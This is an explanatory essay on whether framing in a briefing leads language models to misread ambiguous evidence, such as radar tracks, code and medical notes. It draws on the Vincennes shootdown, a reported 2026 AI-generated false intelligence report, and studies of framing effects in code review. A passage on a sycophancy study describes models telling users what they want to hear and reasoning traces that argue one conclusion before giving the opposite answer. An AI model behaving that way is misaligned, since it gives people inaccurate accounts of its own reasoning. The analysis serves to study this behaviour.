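# Do AI systems misread ambiguous evidence to fit the framing given in a briefing?

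## The question and the background it needs

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a lot of classification. They read evidence such as a sensor log, a block of code, a patient's notes or a news report and label it, for example as hostile or civilian, vulnerable or safe, or one disease or another. Usually a person or another program has already given the model a briefing, which is information that states or implies what the evidence will show. Much real evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it fits two or more explanations about equally well. The question is whether a briefing changes what a model takes such evidence to show.

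### A misread cargo manifest

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military wrongly stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

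According to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military planes were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it. They called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying. The whole account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

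The published facts show a misreading, but not that a briefing caused it. Raw Story reports only that the chatbot was asked to analyse the manifest, which leaves open whether the analyst mentioned weapons or smuggling. A chatbot could reach the same wrong answer without any such hint, for instance by misidentifying a chemical or linking an intercepted message to the wrong ship. It is clearer that the chatbot's mistake, once formatted as a standard report, became a briefing for everyone who planned the interception.

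### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

A much better documented case involves a warship's crew rather than a chatbot. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had recorded what its sensors picked up, second by second, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew believed they saw. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that comparison.

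The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July weekend. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier. Standing guidance told operators to label every track coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 carried a hostile label within its first minute in the air. (The head of US Central Command ordered a correction to that guidance afterwards.)

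About three minutes after take-off, an operator picked up a momentary transponder reply in a military mode, with a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. The airliner was transmitting only its civilian code. The investigators thought that the operator's equipment was still set to the area of the airfield and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness of the control room, a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it, but the contact remained labelled as an F-14.

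According to the recorded data, the aircraft kept climbing as it approached, from 11,230 feet when it was 16 nautical miles away to 12,000 feet at 14 miles and 12,370 feet at 12 miles. But the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture up to date, was reporting over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending and speeding up. His own console would have shown the climb. The officer who advised the captain on air defence also had the altitude available on his console, but he passed the report on without looking. He testified that he had no reason to doubt the men who made it.

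Drawing on advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, the investigators believed that the coordinator, once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, appeared to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". They called this "scenario fulfillment".

This is an opinion, though, and the same investigation also gives more ordinary explanations. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which his listeners mistook for altitudes, or he may have confused the two when reading his display. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched that of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Several people agreed that the aircraft was descending, but they may not have reached that view independently.

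The senior reviewers also disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 identification, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. At a news conference covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said the captain never got clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. On that view, the main effect of the hostile label was that the captain needed proof that the aircraft was not a threat. The timing of the decision to fire somewhat supports Crist's view. The captain had let the aircraft come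 past the 20-mile point at which he had permission to fire, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it, and he decided to fire only after the reports of a descent began.

Anyone who looked at the number could have seen that the aircraft was climbing, but other evidence was ambiguous. The aircraft was at a middling altitude, a little over three miles off the centre of its airway, and silent on the radio. Crowe's review conceded that the altitude fitted either a hostile or a commercial aircraft. The crew took all three observations as signs of an attack, and this interpretation could not be disproved from the data tapes because the observations themselves were accurate. When the facts are right and only their meaning is in dispute, a misreading is harder to catch than a factual error, and this is also true of AI systems.

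The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, was tracking the same aircraft and heard the Vincennes report an F-14. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat, and two of the crew took it for an Iranian pilgrimage flight. Comparing the two ships can't show that the crews' expectations caused the difference in judgement, because the Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not fighting off small boats, and the aircraft was not flying straight at the Sides.

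### A radar contact described as hostile

That comparison is easy to arrange with a language model. Suppose a model does the coordinator's job and receives the track of a single aircraft that is 25 nautical miles out, at 9,000 feet, flying at 350 knots roughly towards the ship, and has not answered two radio calls. Both an airliner soon after take-off and an attacker can look like this. The silence is weak evidence of an attack. The investigators thought the pilots of Flight 655 were probably not monitoring the emergency channel, because they were busy with the climb and had two controllers to talk to.

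The model can be given the same case twice, once with a sentence identifying the contact as hostile and once without it, with nothing else changed. The run without the sentence is the neutral control. If the model answers "hostile" with the sentence and "unknown" in the control, the briefing has changed the verdict. That alone doesn't prove a fault, because a warning from a reliable source is information that a sensible analyst would use too.

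The model's description of the silence is more telling. The log shows that the contact has not replied, so writing "The contact is refusing to identify itself" adds an intention that is not in the log. Similarly, "flying roughly towards the ship" can become "on an attack course". A third run could describe the contact as a scheduled airliner. If the model then took the same two unanswered calls as a sign of a busy cockpit, it would have treated the silence as evidence of attack in one run and of innocence in another, although nothing about the aircraft had changed.

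### How a briefing reaches a model

A sailor who hears a briefing from an officer at the start of a watch and reads an altitude off a screen some hours later can at least remember which information came from which source. A language model receives the briefing and the reading together, as text in a single input.

The text comes from several places. A system prompt holds the standing instructions from whoever set the system up, and might include the line about expected attacks. A user message contains the request. Tool output is whatever other software returns when the model queries it, here the radar track. The text may also include a summary by another agent, meaning another model that works through a task in steps. A program joins these parts into a single sequence, called the context, and cuts it into short chunks called tokens. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability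 for every possible next token. The program picks one and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation.

Special markers show where each part of the input begins, and developers train models to give instructions in a system prompt more weight than instructions in, for example, a web page. But this training mostly concerns which instructions to follow. It does not separate background from observation, since a system prompt can contain measurements and a tool can return someone's opinion. A developer can add headings such as "intelligence" and "sensor data", which may help, but the headings are more text in the same sequence. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, typically also converts images into lists of numbers and processes them alongside the words.

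The order of the label and the evidence affects how a model processes them. In most current language models, each token's internal representation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. If the word "hostile" comes first, it can affect how the model represents "no reply". If the radar log comes first, the label can't affect how the model represents the log, although the final answer still draws on both. The model's own output is also added to its input, so once it has written "the hostile contact" in its opening line, that phrase can affect the rest of its answer.

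Summaries further blur the line between measurement and judgement. "Hostile aircraft closing at 350 knots" combines a measured speed with a judgement that the aircraft is hostile, without marking which is which. The displays on the Vincennes created a similar problem. An operator put an F-14 tag on the track on the large shared display, which could not show altitude in real time. The commanders could see the tag there, but the altitude that might have cast doubt on it was on a smaller console.

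The design therefore allows a briefing to influence how a model interprets a measurement. Training could teach the model to interpret the measurement independently of the briefing, but experiments have to test how well it does so.

### Misses and false alarms

A classifier can miss a real threat, flaw or disease, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting one that is not there. Which error does more harm depends on the job. A briefing that describes a contact as hostile would probably lead to more false alarms, and one that describes it as friendly would probably lead to more misses.

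In threat identification, both false alarms and missed threats can kill. Flight 655 was a false alarm. The Vincennes crew was also worried about missing a real threat, as had happened with the USS Stark, an American frigate that Iraq attacked by mistake in the same waters the year before. A more recent targeting error, a strike on an Iranian school in early 2026, killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a newspaper report that investigators traced the strike to an analyst's missed note and to systems that did not exchange data, so the case shows the harm such an error can do but is not evidence of how a model reads a briefing. The US military does use general-purpose models, however. Desmarais (2026), in *AI on the battlefield*, describes its use of Claude and its turn to OpenAI after a dispute with Anthropic over guardrails.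 According to The Jerusalem Post, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

The problem also arises, in a less obvious form, in code review, where the briefing may be a comment above a function saying that its input is already safe, or a note from the author calling a change a routine clean-up. If a reviewer misses a vulnerability, it goes out to every user of the software and may sit there for years before an attacker finds it. A false alarm takes an engineer an hour to check, but after enough of them, engineers stop reading the warnings and start to miss real vulnerabilities.

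In medical diagnosis, the briefing is often a referral note that names a suspected disease. A miss delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to a biopsy, drug or operation the patient did not need. If the note names the wrong disease and the system gives the same diagnosis, the patient gets both a false alarm for the disease in the note and a miss for the one they have.

In incident coding, probably the least familiar of these jobs, researchers and monitoring organisations turn news reports of violence into database entries recording what happened, who did it and to whom. A report may say only that gunmen attacked a village, while the surrounding text blames a particular group. A miss leaves an attack out of the record, and a false alarm may attribute it to people who had no part in it. One wrong entry does little harm, but thousands that err in the same direction could mislead analysts,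 who use the totals to judge who is escalating a conflict.

A system can have high overall accuracy even if it misreads evidence to fit its briefing. Suppose a system reviews 1,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, and accepts a claim in the briefing that the whole code base is safe. If it therefore passes every function, it is right 99 per cent of the time but misses all ten vulnerable functions.

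## When following a briefing is reasonable and when it is misreading

The reviewer that passed all 1,000 functions trusted its briefing too much. A reviewer that ignored every briefing would also do badly, because the people who write briefings often know things that are hard to see in the code. If we estimate numerically how strongly the briefing and the evidence each support a verdict, we can work out how much to trust the briefing and which part of a changed verdict is misreading.

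### Bayes' rule and the radar contact

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds. If a contact has one chance in ten of being hostile, the odds are 1 to 9, and the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The prior is the odds, before the observation, that the contact is hostile rather than harmless. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the contact is hostile than if it is harmless. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to 1, the more ambiguous the observation.

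An aircraft 25 nautical miles out has not answered two radio calls. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten such contacts is an attacker and the rest are airliners. The aircraft's height, speed and heading fit both equally well, but 60 per cent of attackers would leave both calls unanswered, against 30 per cent of airliners. The silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 1:9 to 2:9, or a probability of 18 per cent.

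If a briefing also calls the contact hostile, and its source gives this label to 90 per cent of hostile contacts and 10 per cent of harmless ones, the label has a likelihood ratio of 9. It raises the prior from 10 to 50 per cent before the model counts the silence. The silence then doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The gap between 18 per cent without the briefing and 67 per cent with it is large but legitimate, because the silence doubles the odds in both cases.

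Suppose instead that the word "hostile" leads the model to treat the silence as six times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner. Its estimate then rises to 86 per cent. The extra 19 points come from misreading the evidence, since the label contained no new information about how often airliners miss radio calls.

| | Prior odds | Ratio given to the silence | Probability of "hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
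| No briefing | 1 to 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Trusted briefing | 1 to 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Trusted briefing, silence misread | 1 to 1 | 6 | 86% |
| Briefing set aside, silence misread | 1 to 9 | 6 | 40% |

The last row describes a model that discounts the label when setting its prior but still lets the label affect how it interprets the silence. Such a model could truthfully report that it gave the briefing no weight as evidence, but its answer would be more than twice what it should be.

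### When a briefing may change the ratio

Some changes in the likelihood ratio are correct rather than misreadings. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both correctly see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones has them and concludes the opposite.

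The radar case can work the same way. If the briefing reports that every airline on the route confirmed this morning that its crews are monitoring the emergency channel, perhaps only 10 per cent of airliners would stay silent. The ratio is then 60 divided by 10, or 6, which was a distortion without the airlines' confirmation but is now correct.

Whether it is reasonable to follow a briefing depends on the kind of information it contains. Jern and colleagues proved a version of this for simple networks of causes and effects. If background beliefs bear on the data only through the hypothesis, then two people who agree on how the hypothesis produces the data must agree on whether the data count for or against it, however different their priors. They can rightly disagree only if some other factor, such as who is playing white, also affects the data. A briefing that says "The contact is hostile"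 concerns only the hypothesis, so it shouldn't change whether silence counts as evidence of hostility, but "Airline crews are listening today" can change this because it concerns how silence comes about.

This distinction casts doubt on the best-known evidence that people misread. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more confident in their views. The paper's explanation is that people take confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. Jern and colleagues showed that correct reasoning could produce the same result if participants assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe and that most researchers disagreed with them. This does not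 establish that the 1979 participants were thinking this way.

A language model can also explain away an airliner-like climb by supposing that an attacker is imitating an airliner. This is reasonable if the model has been given a sound warning that attackers will do this, because the warning makes a steady climb weaker evidence of innocence. But if the model supplies the idea of imitation itself, because the briefing said "hostile" and the climb did not fit, it has invented a reason to keep its verdict.

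### Threshold and discrimination

Many systems return a label without a probability. The label depends on how the system reads the evidence and on its decision threshold, and a briefing might change either. Signal detection theory is the usual tool for distinguishing a cautious or overeager observer from one that discriminates poorly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* describes accuracy as depending on how well the observer can tell the two states of the world apart and how much evidence it requires before it responds.

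The calculation needs two shares. Hits are the share of hostile contacts that the system reports as hostile, and false alarms are the share of harmless contacts that it reports as hostile. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, and c measures the threshold. A positive c means the system tends not to report, and a negative c means it reports readily.

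Suppose a model without a briefing scores 70 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.37 and a c of 0.16. With a hostile briefing, it scores 85 per cent hits and 37 per cent false alarms. Its d′ is still 1.37, so it is no better at telling hostile contacts from others, but its c has fallen to −0.35. Among 1,000 contacts of which 100 are hostile, the briefed model catches 15 more hostile contacts and raises 153 more false alarms.

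People shift in this way when simply asked to. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants looking for targets had an average c of 0.73 when told to avoid false alarms and −0.13 when the instructions stressed finding targets, while d′ stayed similar. A change in c with a steady d′ does not necessarily mean that the observer sees the same thing and has only become more willing to report it.

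*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* shows why that conclusion does not follow. In it, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which outward-pointing tails make a line look longer and inward-pointing tails make it look shorter. Ten simulated observers judged whether lines of 5 and 7 centimetres were short or long. The simulation made each line look 13 per cent longer or shorter, depending on its tails, but kept the cutoff for answering "long" at 6 centimetres. The distortion was therefore entirely in what the observers saw, yet it changed c and not d′. When they reran the simulation with accurate perception and a shifted cutoff, they got similar figures.

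The radar figures have the same defect. The formulas come from a textbook model in which evidence from harmless and hostile contacts forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under that model, the fall in c means that the likelihood ratio above which the system reports a contact fell by half, from about 1.24 to about 0.62. Hits and false alarms alone cannot show whether the system halved the evidence it requires, doubled its prior odds because of the briefing, or read every observation as twice as strong a sign of attack as it was, since each would produce these results.

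A distortion usually changes d′ if it affects some cases more than others. For example, a briefing that made a model misread silence but not altitude would shift the model's judgments of silent airliners but not of communicating ones, which would usually change how much the two groups of contacts overlap. A steady d′ does not rule out misreading, however, because a distortion that shifts every case equally leaves d′ unchanged.

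### Four hard cases

If the analyst who called the contact hostile was looking at the same radar track and radio log as the model, the silence enters the calculation twice, once through the label and once directly. If the label rests only on the silence, the right answer is still 18 per cent. A model that treats the label as independent evidence worth another factor of 2 reaches 31 per cent, and one that gives it the full factor of 9 reaches 67 per cent. This is double counting rather than distorted reading in the strict sense, because the model may have read the silence correctly each time. If nobody told the model where the label came from, whoever wrote the briefing is at fault.

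Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, compares this kind of mistake to a gossip circle. Jill tells Jack something, Jack forgets where he heard it, and he later tells it back to Jill, who should not treat his report as much confirmation. Siegel focuses on a less obvious version, in which Jill believes that Jack is angry with her, the belief makes his face look angry, and she takes his face as further proof. She thinks she is checking her belief against the world, but the belief has already affected what she sees. The misread radar silence has the same structure. The model gives the silence a factor of 6, but only a factor of 2 comes from the silence itself. The remaining factor of 3 comes from the briefing, which the model had already counted in its prior.

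People make this error even when their first guess is good. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018), in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, told participants about two nations testing missiles. One nation had succeeded in one of six attempts and the other in four of six. Then a missile exploded on their border, and the two nations were equally likely to have launched it. The chance that it belonged to the more successful nation is 80 per cent, and participants who had to give a percentage for each nation put it at 78 on average. But since nobody knows who launched the missile, the explosion should raise the estimates of both nations' skill by the same amount. Among participants who were not asked about the source, 14 per cent did that. Another 35 per cent raised their estimate of the more successful nation only, and 12.5 per cent raised both but favoured that nation, which treats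 a reasonable guess about the source as if it had been observed.

Repetition makes this much worse. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models observers who interpret each ambiguous signal as it arrives, remember only the interpretation, and update on that. In the paper's worked example, a clear signal has a likelihood ratio of 2 and an ambiguous one has a ratio of 1, so an ambiguous signal should change nothing. One observer starts out giving the truth a probability of 75 per cent, and the other gives it 25 per cent. The first eight entries are three clear signals for the truth, one against it, three ambiguous signals and a blank. Observers who ignored the ambiguous signals would end at 92 and 57 per cent, both favouring the truth. The observers in the model end at 99 and 14 per cent. An AI system that writes "the contact is refusing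 to identify itself" in its notes, and later reads those notes as data, can make the same error.

Other briefings should change the system's decision but not its probability estimate. Suppose an officer tells the system only that missing an attacker would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors were equally bad, the system should report any contact that is more likely hostile than not. At nine to one, it should report any contact with a probability above 10 per cent, which now includes the one at 18 per cent. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes this kind of adjustment to payoffs as a normal feature of an observer's criterion. The estimate itself should stay at 18 per cent. If it rises, the harm a mistake would do has influenced the system's assessment of whether the contact is hostile.

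If headquarters withdraws the label because an analyst confused two tracks, the model should return to 18 per cent, as if it had never seen the label. If headquarters says only that it can no longer confirm the label, some of the label's weight may fairly remain. After a complete retraction, any remaining effect is unwarranted, whether it is in the model's prior or in its reading of the evidence. The model's wording gives some indication of which. If it still describes the silence as a refusal, it has kept the interpretation and lost the raw signal, like the observers modelled by Fryer and colleagues.

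The guidance on the Vincennes to label tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" was an order about labels and gave little or no evidence about any particular aircraft. A model that follows such an order can write "hostile" and still put the probability that the aircraft is hostile at 18 per cent, in which case it has obeyed the order without misreading the evidence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) similarly explains sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, as an effect of the user's view on the answer alone. In support, it describes reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before answering, in which the model argues for one conclusion and then gives the opposite answer. A person who sees only the final label cannot know whether the model concluded it from the evidence or was instructed to use it.

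### The argument that models misread, premise by premise

The charge against language models can now be set out as an argument:

1. A model's verdicts change when only the briefing changes.
2. The briefing does not warrant the change.
3. The change lies in the reading of the evidence, and not in the threshold or in obedience.

If all three claims are true, the briefing distorts the model's reading. Each claim needs different evidence.

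A changed verdict is the easiest to establish. Establishing it takes a neutral control and several runs of each version, because a model's verdict may flip between identical runs. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) did something close to this with six models: Llama 3.2 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models gave probabilities for how a conversation would end, whether an act was moral, or whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. All six gave an outcome a higher probability when the user claimed to believe in it. If the study's logarithms are natural ones, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.2 for the smallest Llama. None of the six is a leading model of late 2026.

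It is harder to say whether such a shift is warranted, because an opinion can be evidence. Atwell and colleagues therefore added a condition in which an unspecified third person held the belief. For GPT-4o-mini, the third person's belief was enough to produce most of the shift, and changing "a named person believes" to "I believe" added only 8 per cent to the odds. For the smallest Llama, almost the whole effect came from attributing the belief to the user. The comparison isolates a bias towards users if the user is no better informed than the third person. It does not show whether the models gave the third person's opinion the right weight.

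Atwell and colleagues used Bayes' rule as a stricter check. They asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, then compared the model's answer with the one those numbers implied. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical error was 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where GPT-4o-mini had been giving evidence too little weight, adding the user's opinion reduced its error by 0.10. Its answers improved because the opinion pushed them in the right direction, not because it weighed the evidence better, so better answers after a briefing do not prove that the model used the briefing well.

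To show that a briefing caused an unwarranted change in a model's answers, an experimenter has to tell the model how reliable the source is, so that there is a right answer to compare with. Attaching the word "hostile" to contacts at random is not enough, because the model has not been told that the label carries no information. Suppose the model in the radar example treated the label as having a likelihood ratio of 9, kept the same threshold, and made no error in reading the evidence. If the experimenter labelled every contact hostile, the model's false alarm rate would still rise from 20 per cent to about 78 per cent.

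Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can strictly refute Bayesian updating, since a subject might hold some wider set of beliefs under which the response makes sense. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for measuring whether a model's starting belief predicts its later changes of mind, also points out that single cases are especially weak evidence. But wider beliefs become a less plausible explanation when the briefing states the source's error rate and the model still shifts its belief too far in case after case.

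Another check, which requires no error rate, is to vary the order of the evidence. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly discusses the widely held principle that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. A model has the same total evidence whether it sees the label or the radio log first. If its probabilities differ between the two orders, at least one of them is wrong, unless the order itself carries information.

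The most direct way to find where the change occurred is to ask the model how often an airliner would leave two calls unanswered. A label without supporting evidence gives no reason to revise that estimate, so if it drops from 30 to 10 per cent when the word "hostile" appears, the ratio has changed from 2 to 6 and the threshold is not involved. Atwell and colleagues collected such estimates only without the user's opinion, so their results cannot show whether the opinion changed how the model read the evidence.

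Obedience is harder to rule out, because a model inclined to agree can adjust any number it is asked for. Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. A review of Siegel's later book *The Rationality of Perception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the possibility that an anxious speaker sees the same faces in the audience as a calm one and merely judges them differently. No single measure is decisive, so a stronger case would combine the stated likelihoods with how the model describes the log when nobody has asked for a verdict.

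### The case for context-sensitivity

One could object that all of this treats a strength as a defect. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the hypothetical example of a friend in Berkeley who reports seeing a coyote walk past her house. The obvious response is to believe her, but if she reports a polar bear, it is to assume that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. The listener accepts or rejects the same kind of testimony from the same witness depending on whether it fits existing beliefs, which looks like confirmation bias but is plainly sensible.

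Expertise seems to work the same way. Siegel allows that an X-ray may look different to a radiologist, who learns more from it as a result. Being more suspicious of unwelcome evidence also has a benefit. Kelly cites findings that people are better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion, and a flaw still counts against an argument even if it was found through extra scrutiny. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, goes further and argues that people can be rational even when they can predict which way their opinions will drift, although his argument requires giving up standard Bayesian assumptions.

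The strongest form of the objection is that nobody can interpret evidence without context. To say what radio silence shows, one has to assume something about how airline crews behave. Even under the neutral control, the model relies on assumptions from its training. A model that ignored briefings would also be a bad analyst. In the radar example, the source would label 180 of 1,000 contacts hostile and be right about 90 of them. A model that ignored those labels would lose the better of its two clues.

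Most of this is right, but it does not justify the factor of 6. A listener can doubt the friend's report of a polar bear while giving her word the same weight as if she had reported a coyote. Suppose her word multiplies the odds by 1,000 in either case. Odds of 1 to 10 for a coyote become 100 to 1, but odds of 1 to 10 million for a polar bear become only 1 to 10,000.

Training changes how a radiologist reads a film because the radiologist learns how tumours appear on it. This knowledge of how the evidence is produced should help the radiologist distinguish tumours from other features. A referral note containing the word "tumour" doesn't provide that knowledge. If a grey patch looks like a tumour to someone who has read that note, and like a scar when the note is changed to "old scar", the reader has gained no skill and at least one of the readings is wrong.

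Extra scrutiny is also defensible only up to a point. Kelly contrasts it with dogmatism, where a person assumes that any evidence against a true belief must be misleading and so can be ignored. The philosopher Gilbert Harman answers that new evidence may remove the justification for the belief, and with it the justification for ignoring the evidence. A model that has accepted the label "hostile" should therefore reconsider that label when it sees a recorded climb, before suspecting a trick.

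Even when a model handles the briefing perfectly, it is useful to keep its reading of the evidence separate, because someone who has heard the same briefing may otherwise count it twice. Suppose an officer has heard the briefing and already puts the contact at 50 per cent. If the officer treats the model's 67 per cent as an independent judgement, and counts the whole rise from 10 per cent as new evidence, the officer's odds go up eighteen-fold, to a probability of 95 per cent. The right answer is 67 per cent, because the officer had already counted everything except the silence, which only doubles the odds.

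## Framing and anchoring: a changed threshold or a changed reading

A framing effect is a change in an answer caused by how the same facts or task are presented. Anchoring is the pull of a first value or verdict on a later judgement. Researchers usually test language models for both by keeping a case fixed, changing the text around it and counting how many answers change. These counts are adequate evidence that a briefing can change a verdict, but much weaker evidence of whether the model read the evidence differently or only needed less of it before answering. A large study of code review illustrates this problem.

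### The same code with different introductions

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models short pieces of code and asked whether each was safe or vulnerable. Five were open models (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3) and three were commercial (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). None was a leading model by late 2026. The neutral control prompt only asked for a review. The other prompts described the code's author, framed the task in a particular way or reported an earlier check, each in two wordings with a reassuring and an alarming version.

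| What the prompt varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's security background | Principal security engineer, formerly at Google's Project Zero | Newly hired junior developer |
| Author's record on speed | Long-time contributor known for faster code | Newcomer with one earlier contribution, rejected as inefficient |
| Consequences | Recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach |
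| Task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of those guidelines |
| Explicit earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | The analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Implied earlier verdict | The code passed its security checks | It did not pass |

The test set contained 435 vulnerable functions in C or C++, each with a benign counterpart, plus 1,242 vulnerable code samples in Java and 970 in Python. The Java and Python sets had no benign code, so they could show changes in detection but not in false alarms.

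Shahriar and colleagues measured susceptibility as the gap in detection rate between the two versions, divided by the detection rate under the neutral prompt. The average was 33.2 per cent for framing (consequences and task together), 23.5 per cent for an earlier verdict and 18.4 per cent for the author. A model that catches half of all flaws under the neutral prompt would score 33.2 per cent if its detection rate differed by 16.6 percentage points between the two versions.

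The alarming version led to more detections in all 48 comparisons, which covered eight models, two types of wording and three languages. Mentioning the consequences of false alarms cut detection in C and C++ by 25 points on average, while mentioning a breach left it almost unchanged, perhaps because the models already treated a missed flaw as serious. With the task wordings, by contrast, most of the gap came from asking for violations, which raised detection by 16 points.

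The other two kinds of context had less regular effects. GPT 5.2 caught 90 per cent of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when told that an analysis had marked them safe, but only 81 per cent when told it had marked them vulnerable. Mistral Small 3 also shifted against an explicit verdict, but it followed an implied one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about as many C and C++ flaws regardless of the stated author. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this to two opposite effects that cancel out, since with the security wording 12 verdicts changed in the expected direction and 15 in the other. But ordinary variation between runs would produce much the same split, and when they repeated the experiment, they could not distinguish Claude's author effect from zero.

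### What equal movement can show

Across the 48 combinations of model, context and wording in C and C++, each additional percentage point of detections came with an average of 0.994 points of false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable, stayed close to one half. If an alarming briefing had made the models examine code more carefully, they should have found more real flaws without flagging much more benign code. Shahriar and colleagues compare the context to a volume knob that makes a model more or less willing to say "vulnerable" but no better at spotting vulnerabilities.

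This looks like a changed decision threshold, and the measures d′ (discrimination) and c (threshold) seem to confirm it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies these measures to language models' decisions about when to act. The table below gives d′ and c for four of the models after an explicit earlier verdict, calculated from the published detection and false alarm rates.

| Model | Hits / false alarms after "SAFE" | Hits / false alarms after "VULNERABLE" | Change in d′ | Change in c |
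|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28% / 23% | 69% / 68% | 0.16 to 0.05 | 0.66 to −0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20% / 18% | 46% / 39% | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.87 to 0.20 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90% / 89% | 81% / 78% | 0.10 to 0.12 | −1.25 to −0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% / 51% | 89% / 84% | 0.25 to 0.26 | −0.16 to −1.11 |

The threshold measure changes a lot, and d′ changes by no more than sampling error could plausibly explain. But d′ is very small throughout. With the neutral prompt, it was below 0.3 for seven of the eight models and about 0.55 for the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.37 for the only moderately good model in the earlier radar example. With the same prompt, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 91 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 91 per cent of the benign ones.

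When a model can hardly tell vulnerable functions from safe ones, anything that makes it flag more of one group will also make it flag more of the other. The cause could be a lower threshold, a higher prior or a habit of seeing danger in every function. The equal change in flag rates is therefore good evidence that the alarming context did not make the models more careful, but weak evidence about which of these three things changed. The unchanged precision adds little, because half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would also be right half the time.

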